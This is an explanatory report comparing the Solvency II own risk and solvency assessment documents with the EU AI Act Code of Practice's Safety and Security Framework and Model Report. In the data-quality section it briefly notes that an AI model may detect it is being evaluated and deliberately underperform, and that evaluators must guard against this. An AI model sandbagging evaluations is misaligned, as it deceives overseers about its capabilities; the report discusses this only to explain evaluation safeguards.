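# The Solvency II ORSA policy and report compared with AI safety frameworks and model reports

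## What insurers and AI developers must write down about their own risks

European Union law requires insurers and developers of the most capable AI models to assess their own risks and record the findings. Insurers have done this since January 2016 under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). Each must carry out an own risk and solvency assessment, or ORSA, in which it works out what risks it runs and how much capital they call for. Its board approves a policy on how to do the assessment, and its supervisor receives a report on each one. The AI developers have had similar duties since August 2025, and many of the best-known have chosen to meet them by following a voluntary code of practice. A developer that follows the code writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it deals with risk in general, and a Safety and Security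 Model Report for each model it wants to put on the market.

The insurance and AI arrangements look similar at first glance. Each has a standing document and a recurring report, both written by the company. It is less clear whether the ORSA policy and report really correspond to an AI developer's Framework and Model Report. The answer matters because insurers and their supervisors have had a decade to learn what written self-assessment is good for and how it goes wrong, while AI developers have had little more than a year under the EU's rules. Much of that experience is useful to the people who write and read the AI documents if the two pairs do correspond, but the lessons from insurance could mislead them if the pairs only look alike.

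### The ORSA's place in Solvency II

An insurer takes money now against claims that may arrive decades later, and its customers cannot easily check whether it will still be able to pay. The EU addresses this problem with Solvency II, whose founding text is *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009). *EU Solvency II*, from the legal publisher LexisNexis, groups the regime's requirements under capital, governance and reporting. The capital rules determine how much an insurer must hold to absorb losses. The main figure is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), calibrated to give an insurer a 99.5% chance of absorbing one year's losses. The governance rules cover how the company is run, including how it manages risk. The reporting rules give supervisors the information they need to check both.

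Although much of the ORSA is about capital, the European Union put it in the directive's section on governance, directly after the article on risk management. The placement makes sense because, under a later paragraph of the ORSA article, the assessment "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement" (quoted from the online rulebook of EIOPA, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority). If an insurer concludes from its ORSA that it needs more capital than the SCR, that conclusion does not raise its legal requirement. The insurer must still report it to the supervisor, along with the other results of every ORSA.

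Insurers must produce an ORSA as well as calculate the SCR partly because the SCR looks one year ahead and covers only risks that can be quantified. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025), which amends Solvency II, gives climate change as an example of a risk that is hard to quantify or that takes more than a year to cause damage, and its recitals treat the ORSA as the better place for such risks. EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015), published with its guidelines on the ORSA, makes the point more broadly. It calls it crucial that an insurer's board know of all material risks, whether or not the SCR captures them and whether or not they can be quantified.

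Article 45(1) of the directive gives the ORSA three parts. The broadest is the insurer's estimate of its *overall solvency needs*, based on its specific risk profile, business strategy and approved risk tolerance limits, which are ceilings on how much risk the company will carry. Under the guidelines, the insurer quantifies the capital it needs and describes any other means of dealing with its material risks, since capital is a poor remedy for some of them. For example, an insurer worried about an attack on its claims system might do better with backups and a second data centre than with more capital.

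The ORSA also covers *continuous compliance*, which means meeting the legal capital rules at all times, not just on the day the insurer closes its books. EIOPA expects the insurer to look at its own funds (the capital it has available) over the whole period of its business plan. It has to allow for material changes in its risk profile and for capital it will have to repay during that period. The insurer's actuaries also give their view on whether it will keep meeting the rules for technical provisions, which are its reserves for future claims.

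The remaining part is about *deviation from the assumptions behind the SCR*. An insurer may calculate its SCR with a standard formula, which has to make assumptions about insurers' risks because it is meant for the whole industry. If a company writes nearly all its storm cover along one stretch of coast and the formula assumes a wider spread, the SCR will be too low for that company even if the arithmetic is correct. The insurer therefore has to assess whether its own risk profile deviates significantly from the assumptions. EIOPA allows it to start with a qualitative analysis and to quantify the deviation only if that analysis finds it significant.

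The guidelines focus on what an ORSA should achieve and leave the method to the insurer, because the assessment of overall solvency needs is the company's own view of its risks. EIOPA told insurers that they should not regard the ORSA as a compliance exercise. Finding out whether they followed that advice requires evidence beyond the wording of the rules.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

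The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Among much else it covers general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, and it places extra duties on "providers" (in practice, mostly developers) whose models carry what it calls systemic risk. A model falls under a presumption of systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of elementary calculations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the four duties in Article 55(1). A provider must

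- test its models, so as to find systemic risks and reduce them,
- weigh up the systemic risks that its models may pose and act to lessen them,
- keep a record of serious incidents and notify the authorities of them, and
- keep its models secure, both digitally and physically.

None of the four specifies how a developer should do it, or what a sufficient assessment would look like. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from developers, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55, and "the Code" below means that chapter.

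In the statement that accompanies the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk duties. They also worried that the threshold would soon cover far too many, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. The ORSA, by contrast, is a duty of every insurer within the directive's scope, though the amended rules lighten it for small and simple companies.

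Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, but the benefits of signing it are limited. CSET describes them as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as proof of compliance with the Act. The European Commission's own account is weaker. Its *General FAQ* (2025) says that signatories "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance" and that the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. The Commission expects developers that do not sign to explain how their measures meet the Act in some other way, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code, and warns that they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that the Code informs the Commission's judgement of these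 alternative routes, so developers that do not sign are still assessed against it to some extent.

In September 2026, the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It also listed xAI as a signatory of the Safety and Security chapter only, which Reuters had reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi noted in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

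The 21 companies on the list have not necessarily all signed the Safety and Security chapter, because a company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may leave it unsigned. It is reasonable to suppose that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, since they build such models and the page mentions no exception for them. It is unclear whether the smaller companies have.

The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office, which receives Frameworks and Model Reports, has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security reported in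 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month, on 24 August according to the lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions concerned security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how the two companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Uuk (2026) reports this in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, along with an open letter from three civil-society groups complaining that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers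 declare about themselves. The same complaint could be made about ORSA reports, in which insurers assess their own risks.

### What is law and what is guidance

The insurance and AI texts differ in legal force, which affects how much a comparison can rely on a given clause.

Insurance rules have three levels, starting with the directive, which member states must write into national law. According to LexisNexis, the latest amendments apply from 30 January 2027. The second level is Delegated Regulation 2015/35, a Commission act that fills in the detail and applies directly to insurers. The third is EIOPA's guidelines, which are addressed to national supervisors. Each supervisor has two months to confirm that it complies or explain why it does not, and EIOPA publishes any non-compliance.

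The guidelines, the lowest of these levels, list what an ORSA policy should contain. During the consultation, some respondents objected that Union law did not prescribe the documentation and stress testing that EIOPA described. EIOPA granted that not every ORSA requirement follows from Article 45 or the delegated regulation, but answered that documentation is central to the general governance rules and that nobody can plan for the future without analysing unfavourable scenarios.

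AI has a regulation, which binds companies directly without national legislation, and a voluntary code beneath it. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a means of demonstrating compliance until European standards arrive. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but its obligations under Article 55 of the regulation remain.

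In both regimes, hard law requires an assessment and softer text guides the form of the documents. They differ on reporting. The directive itself requires an insurer to inform its supervisor of the results of each ORSA. Article 55 requires a developer to report serious incidents, but the duty to send the AI Office an account of each model's risks without waiting for a request comes from the Code. An insurer that stopped reporting its ORSA results would be breaking the law. The position of a developer that left the Code and stopped sending Model Reports would be much less clear. It would still have to show the AI Office that it complies, but it could partly choose how.

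### Two words with two meanings

"Systemic risk" is the more likely of the two to confuse, because it could appear in both sets of documents. In finance it means a threat to the stability of the financial system, such as a wave of failures or forced sales that spreads between institutions. The 2025 amendments to Solvency II acknowledge that insurers can trigger or amplify such risks, and they allow a supervisor to require an insurer to take information about them into account in its ORSA. The AI Act uses the phrase for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who follow the Code must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A model that helped an amateur produce a pathogen would pose a systemic risk in this sense even if it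 did not affect the financial system. From here on, this report uses the phrase in the AI Act's sense.

"Model" also has a different meaning in each field, though this is less likely to cause lasting confusion. Some insurers calculate their SCR with an *internal model*, their own method, instead of the standard formula. Insurers therefore use an internal model to measure risk, whereas AI developers have to measure the risk that comes from the model itself. Below, "model" on its own means an AI model.

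### Why look to insurance at all?

People who work on AI risk have been urging developers for some time to learn from older industries. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that developers' safety policies are evolving in isolation from those industries. One result is that familiar activities get new names. A more serious one is that safety practices can be out of proportion to the risk, because engineers start from the technology instead of a full account of how harm might occur.

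The commentary lists four traits of AI risk and, for each, looks to an industry with experience of it: the risk changes fast, it often involves an adversary, it is very broad, and it can harm society at large. Finance is included because financial risks also change quickly and come in many kinds. The commentary suggests giving every type of risk an owner and having the owners meet regularly as a committee.

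The last of the four traits complicates any comparison with the ORSA. According to the commentary, most risk management developed to protect a particular person or company. The ORSA belongs to that tradition because it assesses whether the insurer will be able to pay what it owes. Policyholders benefit through the company's survival. An AI developer, however, could have more than enough money to survive any foreseeable loss while its model endangered people who had never heard of it. The ORSA and the AI documents are therefore about harm to different parties.

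*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, chiefly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. The frameworks were stronger on practical features specific to frontier models, such as capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation. However, they often did not explain what the developer means by risk, why it chose a given threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The standards had a more mature structure and vocabulary, but they were abstract and their publishers revise them slowly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's commitment on who within a company answers for systemic risk, partly by noting how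 the commitment reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries.

These come closest to the comparison made here. There seems to be no published work comparing the ORSA policy and report with the Framework and Model Report, though one may exist, since the literature on both sides is scattered. The comparison therefore has to rely mainly on the primary texts, which are the directive and EIOPA's guidelines for insurance, and the AI Act and the Code for AI.

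Two documents can be similar in one respect and different in another, so it helps to compare them on four separate tests. *Content* is whether the paired documents must contain the same kinds of thing. *Unit and timing* is what an assessment covers and when it happens. An ORSA covers a whole company at least once a year, while a Model Report covers one model, with a first version due around its release. *Measure of adequacy* is how a company judges what is enough. Insurers measure this largely in capital, while developers set their own tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. *Effect on decisions* is whether a bad result changes what the company does next. A pair of documents could match closely on content and still differ in their effect on decisions, if one can delay a product and the other is ignored.

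## The standing documents: ORSA policy and Safety and Security Framework

In an ORSA policy, an insurer's board tells the rest of the company how to carry out the ORSA. An AI developer's Framework has a similar place in its regime and a similar purpose, but the developer also uses it to state how much systemic risk it will accept and to defend that choice to the AI Office.

Guideline 4 of EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015) sets out what the ORSA policy should contain. The legal basis is Article 41(3) of the directive, which requires every insurer to have a written policy on risk management. EIOPA reasons that insurers also need a policy for the ORSA because it is part of risk management. The policy is one of four documents that an insurer must have on the ORSA, alongside a record of each ORSA, an internal report and the ORSA report for the supervisor. EIOPA is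 shortening its guidelines, so Guideline 4 may be changed or removed.

The corresponding list for the Framework is in Measure 1.1 of the Code. The table below compares the two lists. A match is close if the insurer and the developer must document much the same kind of thing, and partial if what they document is related but differs in an important way. There is no match if only one list covers the subject, even if the other regime covers it elsewhere.

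| Subject | ORSA policy (Guideline 4) | Framework (Measure 1.1) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | Processes and procedures for conducting the ORSA | High-level description of processes and measures, current and planned, for assessing and reducing systemic risk | Close |
| Limits on risk | Link between risk profile, approved risk tolerance limits and overall solvency needs | Risk acceptance criteria, including systemic risk tiers, with reasons | Partial |
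| Testing | How and how often the insurer runs stress tests and similar analyses | Trigger points for lighter-touch model evaluations, with reasons | Partial |
| Extra assessments | Timing of the ORSA and circumstances that call for an extra one | The same trigger points, since the results can lead to a full assessment | Partial |
| Regular assessments | Frequency of the ORSA, with reasons | No line; the Code itself sets minimum timings | None |
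| Data quality | Data quality standards | No line; the nearest relative is the evaluation standard in Appendix 3 | None |
| Mitigations | No line; the nearest relative is in the insurer's risk-management policies | High-level description of the mitigations needed at each tier | None |
| Forecasts | No line; the nearest relative is the capital projection in the ORSA itself | Estimates of when the developer will pass the highest tier it has reached | None |
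| Outside input | No line | Whether and how governments and other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead | None |
| Responsibility | No line; the nearest relative is in the governance rules of Article 41 | Who is responsible for assessing and reducing systemic risk | None |
| Updating | No line; Article 41(3) requires regular review | How the developer updates the Framework and approves the new version | None |

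Of the eleven subjects, only one matches closely, three match partially and seven have no match. The documents are closer than they look from this count, because other rules cover several of the seven.

### Subjects on both lists

The two documents match most closely in their descriptions of processes. An insurer sets out how it conducts the ORSA, and a developer describes how it deals with systemic risk. The developer's description is somewhat broader because it covers reducing risk as well as assessing it, and includes measures the developer has only planned.

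The ORSA policy and the Safety and Security Framework match less closely on risk limits. Suppose an insurer's board has decided that the company should lose no more than €50 million to storms in any one year. The ORSA policy explains how this risk tolerance limit relates to the insurer's actual storm risk and the capital it needs, but does not have to set or defend the limit. If new business raises the possible loss to €65 million, a reader should be able to work out from the policy how the insurer would respond. For instance, it might buy reinsurance for the extra €15 million, or ask the board for a higher limit and hold more capital.

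An ORSA policy would refer to a limit that the board had approved elsewhere, whereas in a Framework the developer has to state the limit and justify it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows a limit and its consequences in one document. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a specimen for a hypothetical developer. In the August 2025 version, a model reaches one of the tiers for cyber risk if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing the model, the developer must have a way to check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these measures may not be enough for the tier.

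The testing requirements also overlap only in part. Guideline 4 covers *stress tests*, which estimate what a bad event, such as a market crash, would do to an insurer's capital; *sensitivity analyses*, which vary an assumption to see how much the result changes; and *reverse stress tests*, which start from the insurer's failure and work back to what could cause it. The nearest item in Measure 1.1 is the set of trigger points at which a developer runs quick, often automated evaluations of a model. Both the insurer and the developer therefore commit to a programme of tests before they know the results, but a stress test calculates what would happen in hypothetical circumstances, whereas a model evaluation measures what a model can do now.

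The reverse stress test has a better counterpart in systemic risk modelling, which appears elsewhere in the Code. This modelling also starts from the bad outcome, because the developer specifies the pathways that might lead to a given harm. Measure 1.1 does not list this modelling separately, and it would come under the general description of processes.

In the November 2025 version of its specimen, METR has the developer run quick evaluations at trigger points including "each two-fold increase in effective compute, after each post-training phase". Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Other trigger points include giving more teams access to the model, giving the model new tools and using it for significant internal operations. Developers are therefore watching for growth in a model's abilities or in what it has access to, whereas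 insurers carry out an extra ORSA when their business changes. The guidelines' examples of such changes include a new line of business, a major change to reinsurance arrangements and a major change in the mix of assets.

Insurers and developers also respond differently to triggers. An insurer has to perform an ORSA immediately after a significant change in its risk profile. A developer that reaches a trigger point runs the quick evaluations first and moves to a broader or full assessment only if the results warrant it. Insurers follow a process closer to this before major strategic decisions. They have to consider how the decision would change the results of their last assessment, but EIOPA accepts that they can do this without a full ORSA.

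### Subjects on only one list

Guideline 4 requires an insurer to justify how often it performs the ORSA, with particular regard to its risk profile and to how volatile its solvency needs are relative to its capital. Suppose two insurers each have own funds of €100 million. If the first insurer's needs move between €40 million and €50 million, an annual ORSA is probably enough, because even a bad year leaves a wide cushion. If the second insurer's needs move between €70 million and €95 million, one more swing of the same size could use up its capital between two annual assessments, so it has good reason to perform the ORSA more often.

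A developer must justify only the trigger points for its quick evaluations, because the Code fixes the minimum timing of its full assessments. METR's specimen has a blank for this justification, with an instruction to the developer to add its own reasons. This is sensible, since the right reasons depend on how a company trains its models, but developers get no help from the specimen with one of the harder parts of the document.

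Guideline 4 mentions data quality, but Measure 1.1 does not. The closest equivalent in the Code is Appendix 3, which covers model evaluations. It requires evaluations to have *internal validity*, meaning that their results are as accurate as possible for the test setting, and *external validity*, meaning that the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce the results.

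These standards differ from an insurer's because the data comes from different sources. An insurer works largely from records of policies, claims and investments, which must be complete, correct and relevant. A developer produces much of its data by experiment, so the quality of that data depends on how the experiments are designed. A model may also detect that it is being evaluated and underperform, a problem actuaries do not have with claims records. Appendix 3 therefore requires techniques that minimise the risk of such deception and the risk that testers fail to elicit the model's full capabilities.

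A Framework may well cover data quality even though Measure 1.1 does not list it. METR takes the "high-level description" to mean an account of how the developer will meet Commitments 2 to 6 of the Code, which range from identifying risks to keeping the model secure. Its specimen Framework therefore includes a chapter on evaluation standards, which covers the testing teams' qualifications and the resources they need. A developer could interpret the phrase more narrowly and include much less.

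The forecasts are the most unusual part of the Framework. For each systemic risk with tiers, a developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 50% chance of reaching the next cyber tier within nine months and an 80% chance within eighteen. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties, and it may draw on surveys or on estimates made jointly with other developers. The forecasts could give the AI Office some warning, which would help it arrange expertise in advance.

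Guideline 4 has no such line. Insurers do project their capital needs over the period of their business plans, but those figures appear in the ORSA itself, while the ORSA policy sets out the method. A Framework contains the method and some of the figures, so parts of it can go out of date quickly. If a developer finds that a model in training is improving faster than expected, the forecast in its Framework is wrong even though none of its procedures has changed. The developer must keep the forecasts up to date, so it may have to revise its Framework more often than an insurer revises its ORSA policy.

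The line on outside input requires a developer to describe whether governments and other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model and, if so, by what process. This is separate from any influence that independent evaluators have through their tests. The line does not require the developer to consult anyone, so a company could comply by writing that outsiders have no influence, which would still give the AI Office some information. An insurer makes no equivalent statement in its ORSA policy. The guidelines rely on challenge from inside the company, where the board is supposed to steer the ORSA and question its results.

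### Is the Framework the wider document?

Insurers also document mitigations, responsibilities and updating, but the rules on these subjects are outside Guideline 4. A Framework may serve the purposes of several insurance documents, including the risk-management policy and the statement of risk tolerance limits as well as the ORSA policy, which would explain much of the mismatch.

The insurance rules largely support this. EIOPA's *Risk Management*, the rulebook page for Article 44 of the directive, describes the risk-management system as the strategies, processes and reporting procedures that an insurer needs to identify, measure, monitor, manage and report its risks. According to another page of EIOPA's rulebook, the delegated regulation requires insurers to have written policies that categorise their material risks by type and set out the approved risk tolerance limits for each type. Guideline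 4 refers to these limits. A developer does the same job in its Framework when it sets tiers or other acceptance criteria for each systemic risk it has identified.

The same set of policies includes measures similar to a developer's mitigations. Article 260 of the delegated regulation, as reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 260 Risk management areas*, requires an insurer's policy on underwriting and reserving to include the actions it takes against losses from inadequate pricing or reserves. For investments, EIOPA's text of the article requires actions to ensure that the insurer takes account of its approved risk tolerance limits and its solvency position. A developer states in advance what mitigations it would need once a model reached a certain capability tier, whereas an insurer describes what it does all the time to manage the risk.

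The rules on responsibility are more alike. The amended Article 41 (EUR-Lex) requires an insurer to appoint different people to run risk management, actuarial work, compliance and internal audit, with exceptions mainly for small companies. The Code gives developers a model arrangement that counts as sufficient, in which the executive who monitors systemic risk cannot also be in charge of research or product development. Both separations are meant to stop the people who gain from taking a risk from being the only ones who judge it.

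The Framework, then, combines jobs that insurers spread over several documents. But Guideline 4 requires the ORSA policy to include details of stress testing and data quality, which a developer may leave out of its Framework or mention only in general terms. The Framework also covers only systemic risk, whereas an insurer's risk-management policies cover the risks of the whole business, from underwriting to investment and operations. EIOPA's text of Article 41(3) requires further policies on internal control, internal audit and, where relevant, outsourcing. A developer that was close to running out of money would not have to mention it in its Framework unless the shortage threatened its work on safety.

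Part of the difference is only in how companies arrange their paperwork. Under EIOPA's guidelines on governance, the ORSA is part of the risk-management system, although it has separate guidelines. Insurers do not have to keep their own documents separate, because EIOPA lets them refer to existing documents instead of drafting new ones. An insurer could put its ORSA policy, risk tolerance limits and risk-management policies in one volume, and the result would look much more like a Framework. It would still lack forecasts of when the company expected to reach a new level of risk, and it would not describe how outsiders influence the company's decisions.

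Even after such a merger, the documents would differ in how much they have to justify. Guideline 4 requires an insurer to justify only the frequency of its ORSA, while Measure 1.1 requires a developer to justify its trigger points, acceptance criteria and forecasts. Staff can follow an ORSA policy without knowing why the board chose each rule, but a developer has to persuade readers outside the company that the rules in its Framework are good enough.

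### Who approves, revises and sees the documents

An insurer's board must approve the ORSA policy. Guideline 4 and Article 41(3) both require this, and Article 41(3) requires the approval in advance. The Code requires a developer to have its Framework "confirmed", which the glossary defines as having the approvals that the developer's own governance procedures require. The developer therefore decides whether its board, a committee or an executive approves the Framework. The model arrangement for responsibilities includes a board committee or independent body that oversees the handling of systemic risk, but that oversight does not amount to approving the Framework. The developer must still explain in the Framework how it will determine that an updated version is confirmed, so the AI Office can find out how the decision is made.

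A developer must confirm its first Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission under the AI Act that it has, or will have, a model with systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must then give the AI Office access within five business days. A developer that uses all the time allowed will therefore provide its Framework about a week before release, which gives the AI Office enough time to read it but probably too little to question the method and get changes made.

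Insurers review their written policies at least once a year and adapt them after any significant change in the area concerned. From 30 January 2027, according to EUR-Lex, small and non-complex insurers can wait up to five years between reviews unless their supervisor wants them sooner. All developers, including small ones, must carry out a Framework assessment at least every 12 months. When a developer changes its Framework, it adds a changelog with a version number, a date, and a description of what changed and why. Guideline 4 does not require a changelog for the ORSA policy, so a supervisor that wanted to know how the policy had developed might have to compare old versions.

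The two documents differ most in who receives them. The AI Office receives the full, unredacted Framework, and every confirmed update within five business days, without having to request them. EIOPA's guidelines contain no equivalent rule for the ORSA policy. They require four documents, of which only the ORSA report is by definition for the supervisor, and the directive's own reporting duty concerns the results of the assessment.

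A supervisor can nevertheless obtain the policy. Article 35 of the directive requires insurers to submit the information needed for supervision, and Article 36 includes the ORSA in what supervisors review. Insurers will also describe their system of governance in a regular report to supervisors, normally every three years under the amended rules, but the description could leave out most of the policy's contents. Most supervisors probably see an ORSA policy when they request it or carry out a review. National rules may go further, and some supervisors may well collect the policies routinely.

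The public sees less of both documents. A developer has to publish a summary of its Framework only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safety or security measures. Insurers publish an annual report on their solvency and financial condition, which also describes their system of governance. However, neither Guideline 4 nor Article 41(3) requires them to publish the ORSA policy or a summary of it.

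### State of the art or the insurer's own method

A developer's Framework must be "state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines this as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what the developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce that risk. The standard therefore depends on what other developers do. If most of them adopt a better way of testing for cyber risk, it becomes best practice, and a Framework that was ahead of the field last year may no longer meet the standard.

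This makes it hard to write a template. METR says it does not believe its specimen is state of the art. Even a much better specimen could fall short if every developer copied it, because the shared text would then be best practice, and the state of the art is by definition beyond best practice.

Insurers have more freedom, because EIOPA lets them choose how to assess their overall solvency needs. Simple stress tests may be enough for one insurer, while another builds a sophisticated model of the capital it needs, and that model does not have to meet the legal requirements for calculating the SCR. The method must suit the purpose of the ORSA and be proportionate to the risks. Supervisors have more specific expectations for the other two parts of the assessment, continuous compliance and deviation from the assumptions behind the SCR. No part of the assessment requires an insurer to show that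 its method is better than the industry's usual practice.

The Code applies "state of the art" flexibly. Its recitals allow a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk, and they welcome alternatives that produce equal or better safety more efficiently. A developer must keep a record of why it chose a particular method, in case the AI Office asks to see it. The two regimes are quite close here, since EIOPA also expects insurers to be able to demonstrate the rationale for their assessment.

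The remaining difference probably reflects the rules that surround each document. If an insurer chooses a poor method for its ORSA, the SCR still obliges it to hold a minimum amount of capital, and the law regulates how it calculates that amount. Developers have no comparable standard calculation for systemic risk. The Code could have prescribed particular tests instead, but evaluation methods change so quickly that a fixed list would soon have been out of date. Tying the standard to the frontier avoids that problem, but a developer may not know whether its Framework still meets the standard, because competitors may be using better methods that they have not published.

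## The reports of results: ORSA report and Model Report

In an ORSA report, an insurer gives its supervisor its conclusions about its risks and capital. In a Model Report, a developer gives the AI Office its conclusions about a model and much of the evidence behind them, including samples of what the model wrote during tests. Insurers must also document their evidence, but they keep it in a separate internal file, the ORSA record, so comparing only the two reports would greatly understate how much insurers document.

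### The four parts of an ORSA report

Article 306 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35 sets out what an ORSA report must contain. The text is in EIOPA's *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report*, a page of its online rulebook. An insurer must present

- the qualitative and quantitative results of its ORSA, and the conclusions it draws from them,
- the methods and main assumptions it used,
- its overall solvency needs, compared with the capital the law requires and with its own funds, and
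- the extent to which the SCR fails to reflect its quantifiable risks, with figures if it has found significant deviations.

Suppose an insurer has own funds of €130 million and an SCR of €100 million, and estimates its overall solvency needs at €118 million. Its own funds exceed the SCR by €30 million, but exceed its estimated needs by only €12 million. The third point of Article 306 requires it to report all three figures to the supervisor. If it also finds that the standard formula understates its storm risk by €10 million, and considers that significant, it reports this under the fourth point.

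The supervisor could not have worked out the €10 million by subtracting the SCR from the overall solvency needs. EIOPA warns that the two amounts are not readily comparable, because an insurer may use a different confidence level or time horizon for its own estimate, or allow for actions its managers would take in a crisis. An insurer that plans over five years might get a much higher figure than its SCR even if the standard formula suited it perfectly. The supervisor therefore needs to know the insurer's methods and assumptions to interpret the comparison.

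The European Commission adopted changes to the delegated regulation in October 2025, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025). It published them on 18 February 2026 as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026). In its summary of the main changes, the Commission says that it has streamlined the public report on solvency and financial condition and the regular supervisory report, in which insurers give supervisors a broader account of their business. It does not mention the ORSA report there.

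The ORSA report may become more important under the amended rules, which let an insurer leave several subjects out of its regular supervisory report if the ORSA report already covers them. These include its stress tests, its material risks outside the SCR, and any foreseeable danger of falling below its capital requirements. The regular supervisory report must still describe how the insurer carries out its ORSA and how the assessment fits into its decision-making. A supervisor who wants to understand both the process and the results may therefore need to read both reports. The amended rules also require insurers to submit both reports in a searchable, machine-readable format.

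### What the ORSA must cover from January 2027

The 2025 amendments to the directive widen the ORSA from 30 January 2027. Article 306 requires an insurer to report the results of its ORSA, so anything the amendments add to the assessment should also appear in the report, even if the wording of Article 306 stays the same.

Every insurer will have to analyse the state of the economy and how the economy and financial markets might develop. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, this analysis must cover at least interest rates, market indices, inflation, the insurer's links with other financial companies, climate change, pandemics and other catastrophes. Small insurers must do this analysis too, but its depth depends on the nature of their risks and the scale and complexity of their business.

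Insurers will also have to assess their liquidity, meaning whether they could pay policyholders and others on time, even under stress. A solvent insurer, whose assets are worth more than its liabilities, could still fail to pay next month's claims if most of those assets were office buildings.

A supervisor that gives its reasons can also require a *macroprudential* analysis, which concerns the stability of the financial system as a whole. The insurer would then have to consider how threats to the system, such as an economic downturn or herd behaviour among investors, might affect its business, and whether its own activities could affect markets and become a source of systemic risk in the financial sense. Small and non-complex insurers do not have to do this analysis, and others can avoid it with their supervisor's prior approval.

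The second half of that analysis is new to the ORSA. Suppose many insurers hold the same corporate bonds and would all sell them after a downgrade. An insurer's ORSA would normally estimate how much the insurer would lose if the bonds' price fell. Its supervisor could now also require it to analyse how far its own sales would push the price down, which matters more to other investors than to the insurer. Supervisors must pass the results of these assessments to the authorities responsible for financial stability, according to The European Actuary's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025).

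National supervisors already had reason to look for climate scenarios in the ORSA, because EIOPA had issued an Opinion on how they should oversee insurers' use of them. The law firm CMS summarises the Opinion in *Opinion on the supervision of the use of climate change risk scenarios*. The amendments give climate scenarios a firmer legal basis by adding climate change to the directive's article on the ORSA and creating a separate article, 45a, on the scenarios.

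### What a Model Report contains

The Code's list for the Model Report is much longer than Article 306 and takes up five measures, 7.1 to 7.5, in the text on the Future of Life Institute's website.

Under Measure 7.1, a developer gives a high-level description of the model's architecture, what the model can do and tends to do, how the developer trained it and on what data, and how it differs from the developer's other models. The developer also explains how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, including any use in building or testing other models. It lists the versions that it offers or uses and how their risks and mitigations differ. The developer also specifies how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the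 model receives before a user types anything.

Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and to give details of the safety margins it has applied. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, it might write that its conclusion about cyberattacks depends on the model being unable to run programs on its own for more than an hour. Finally, it must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

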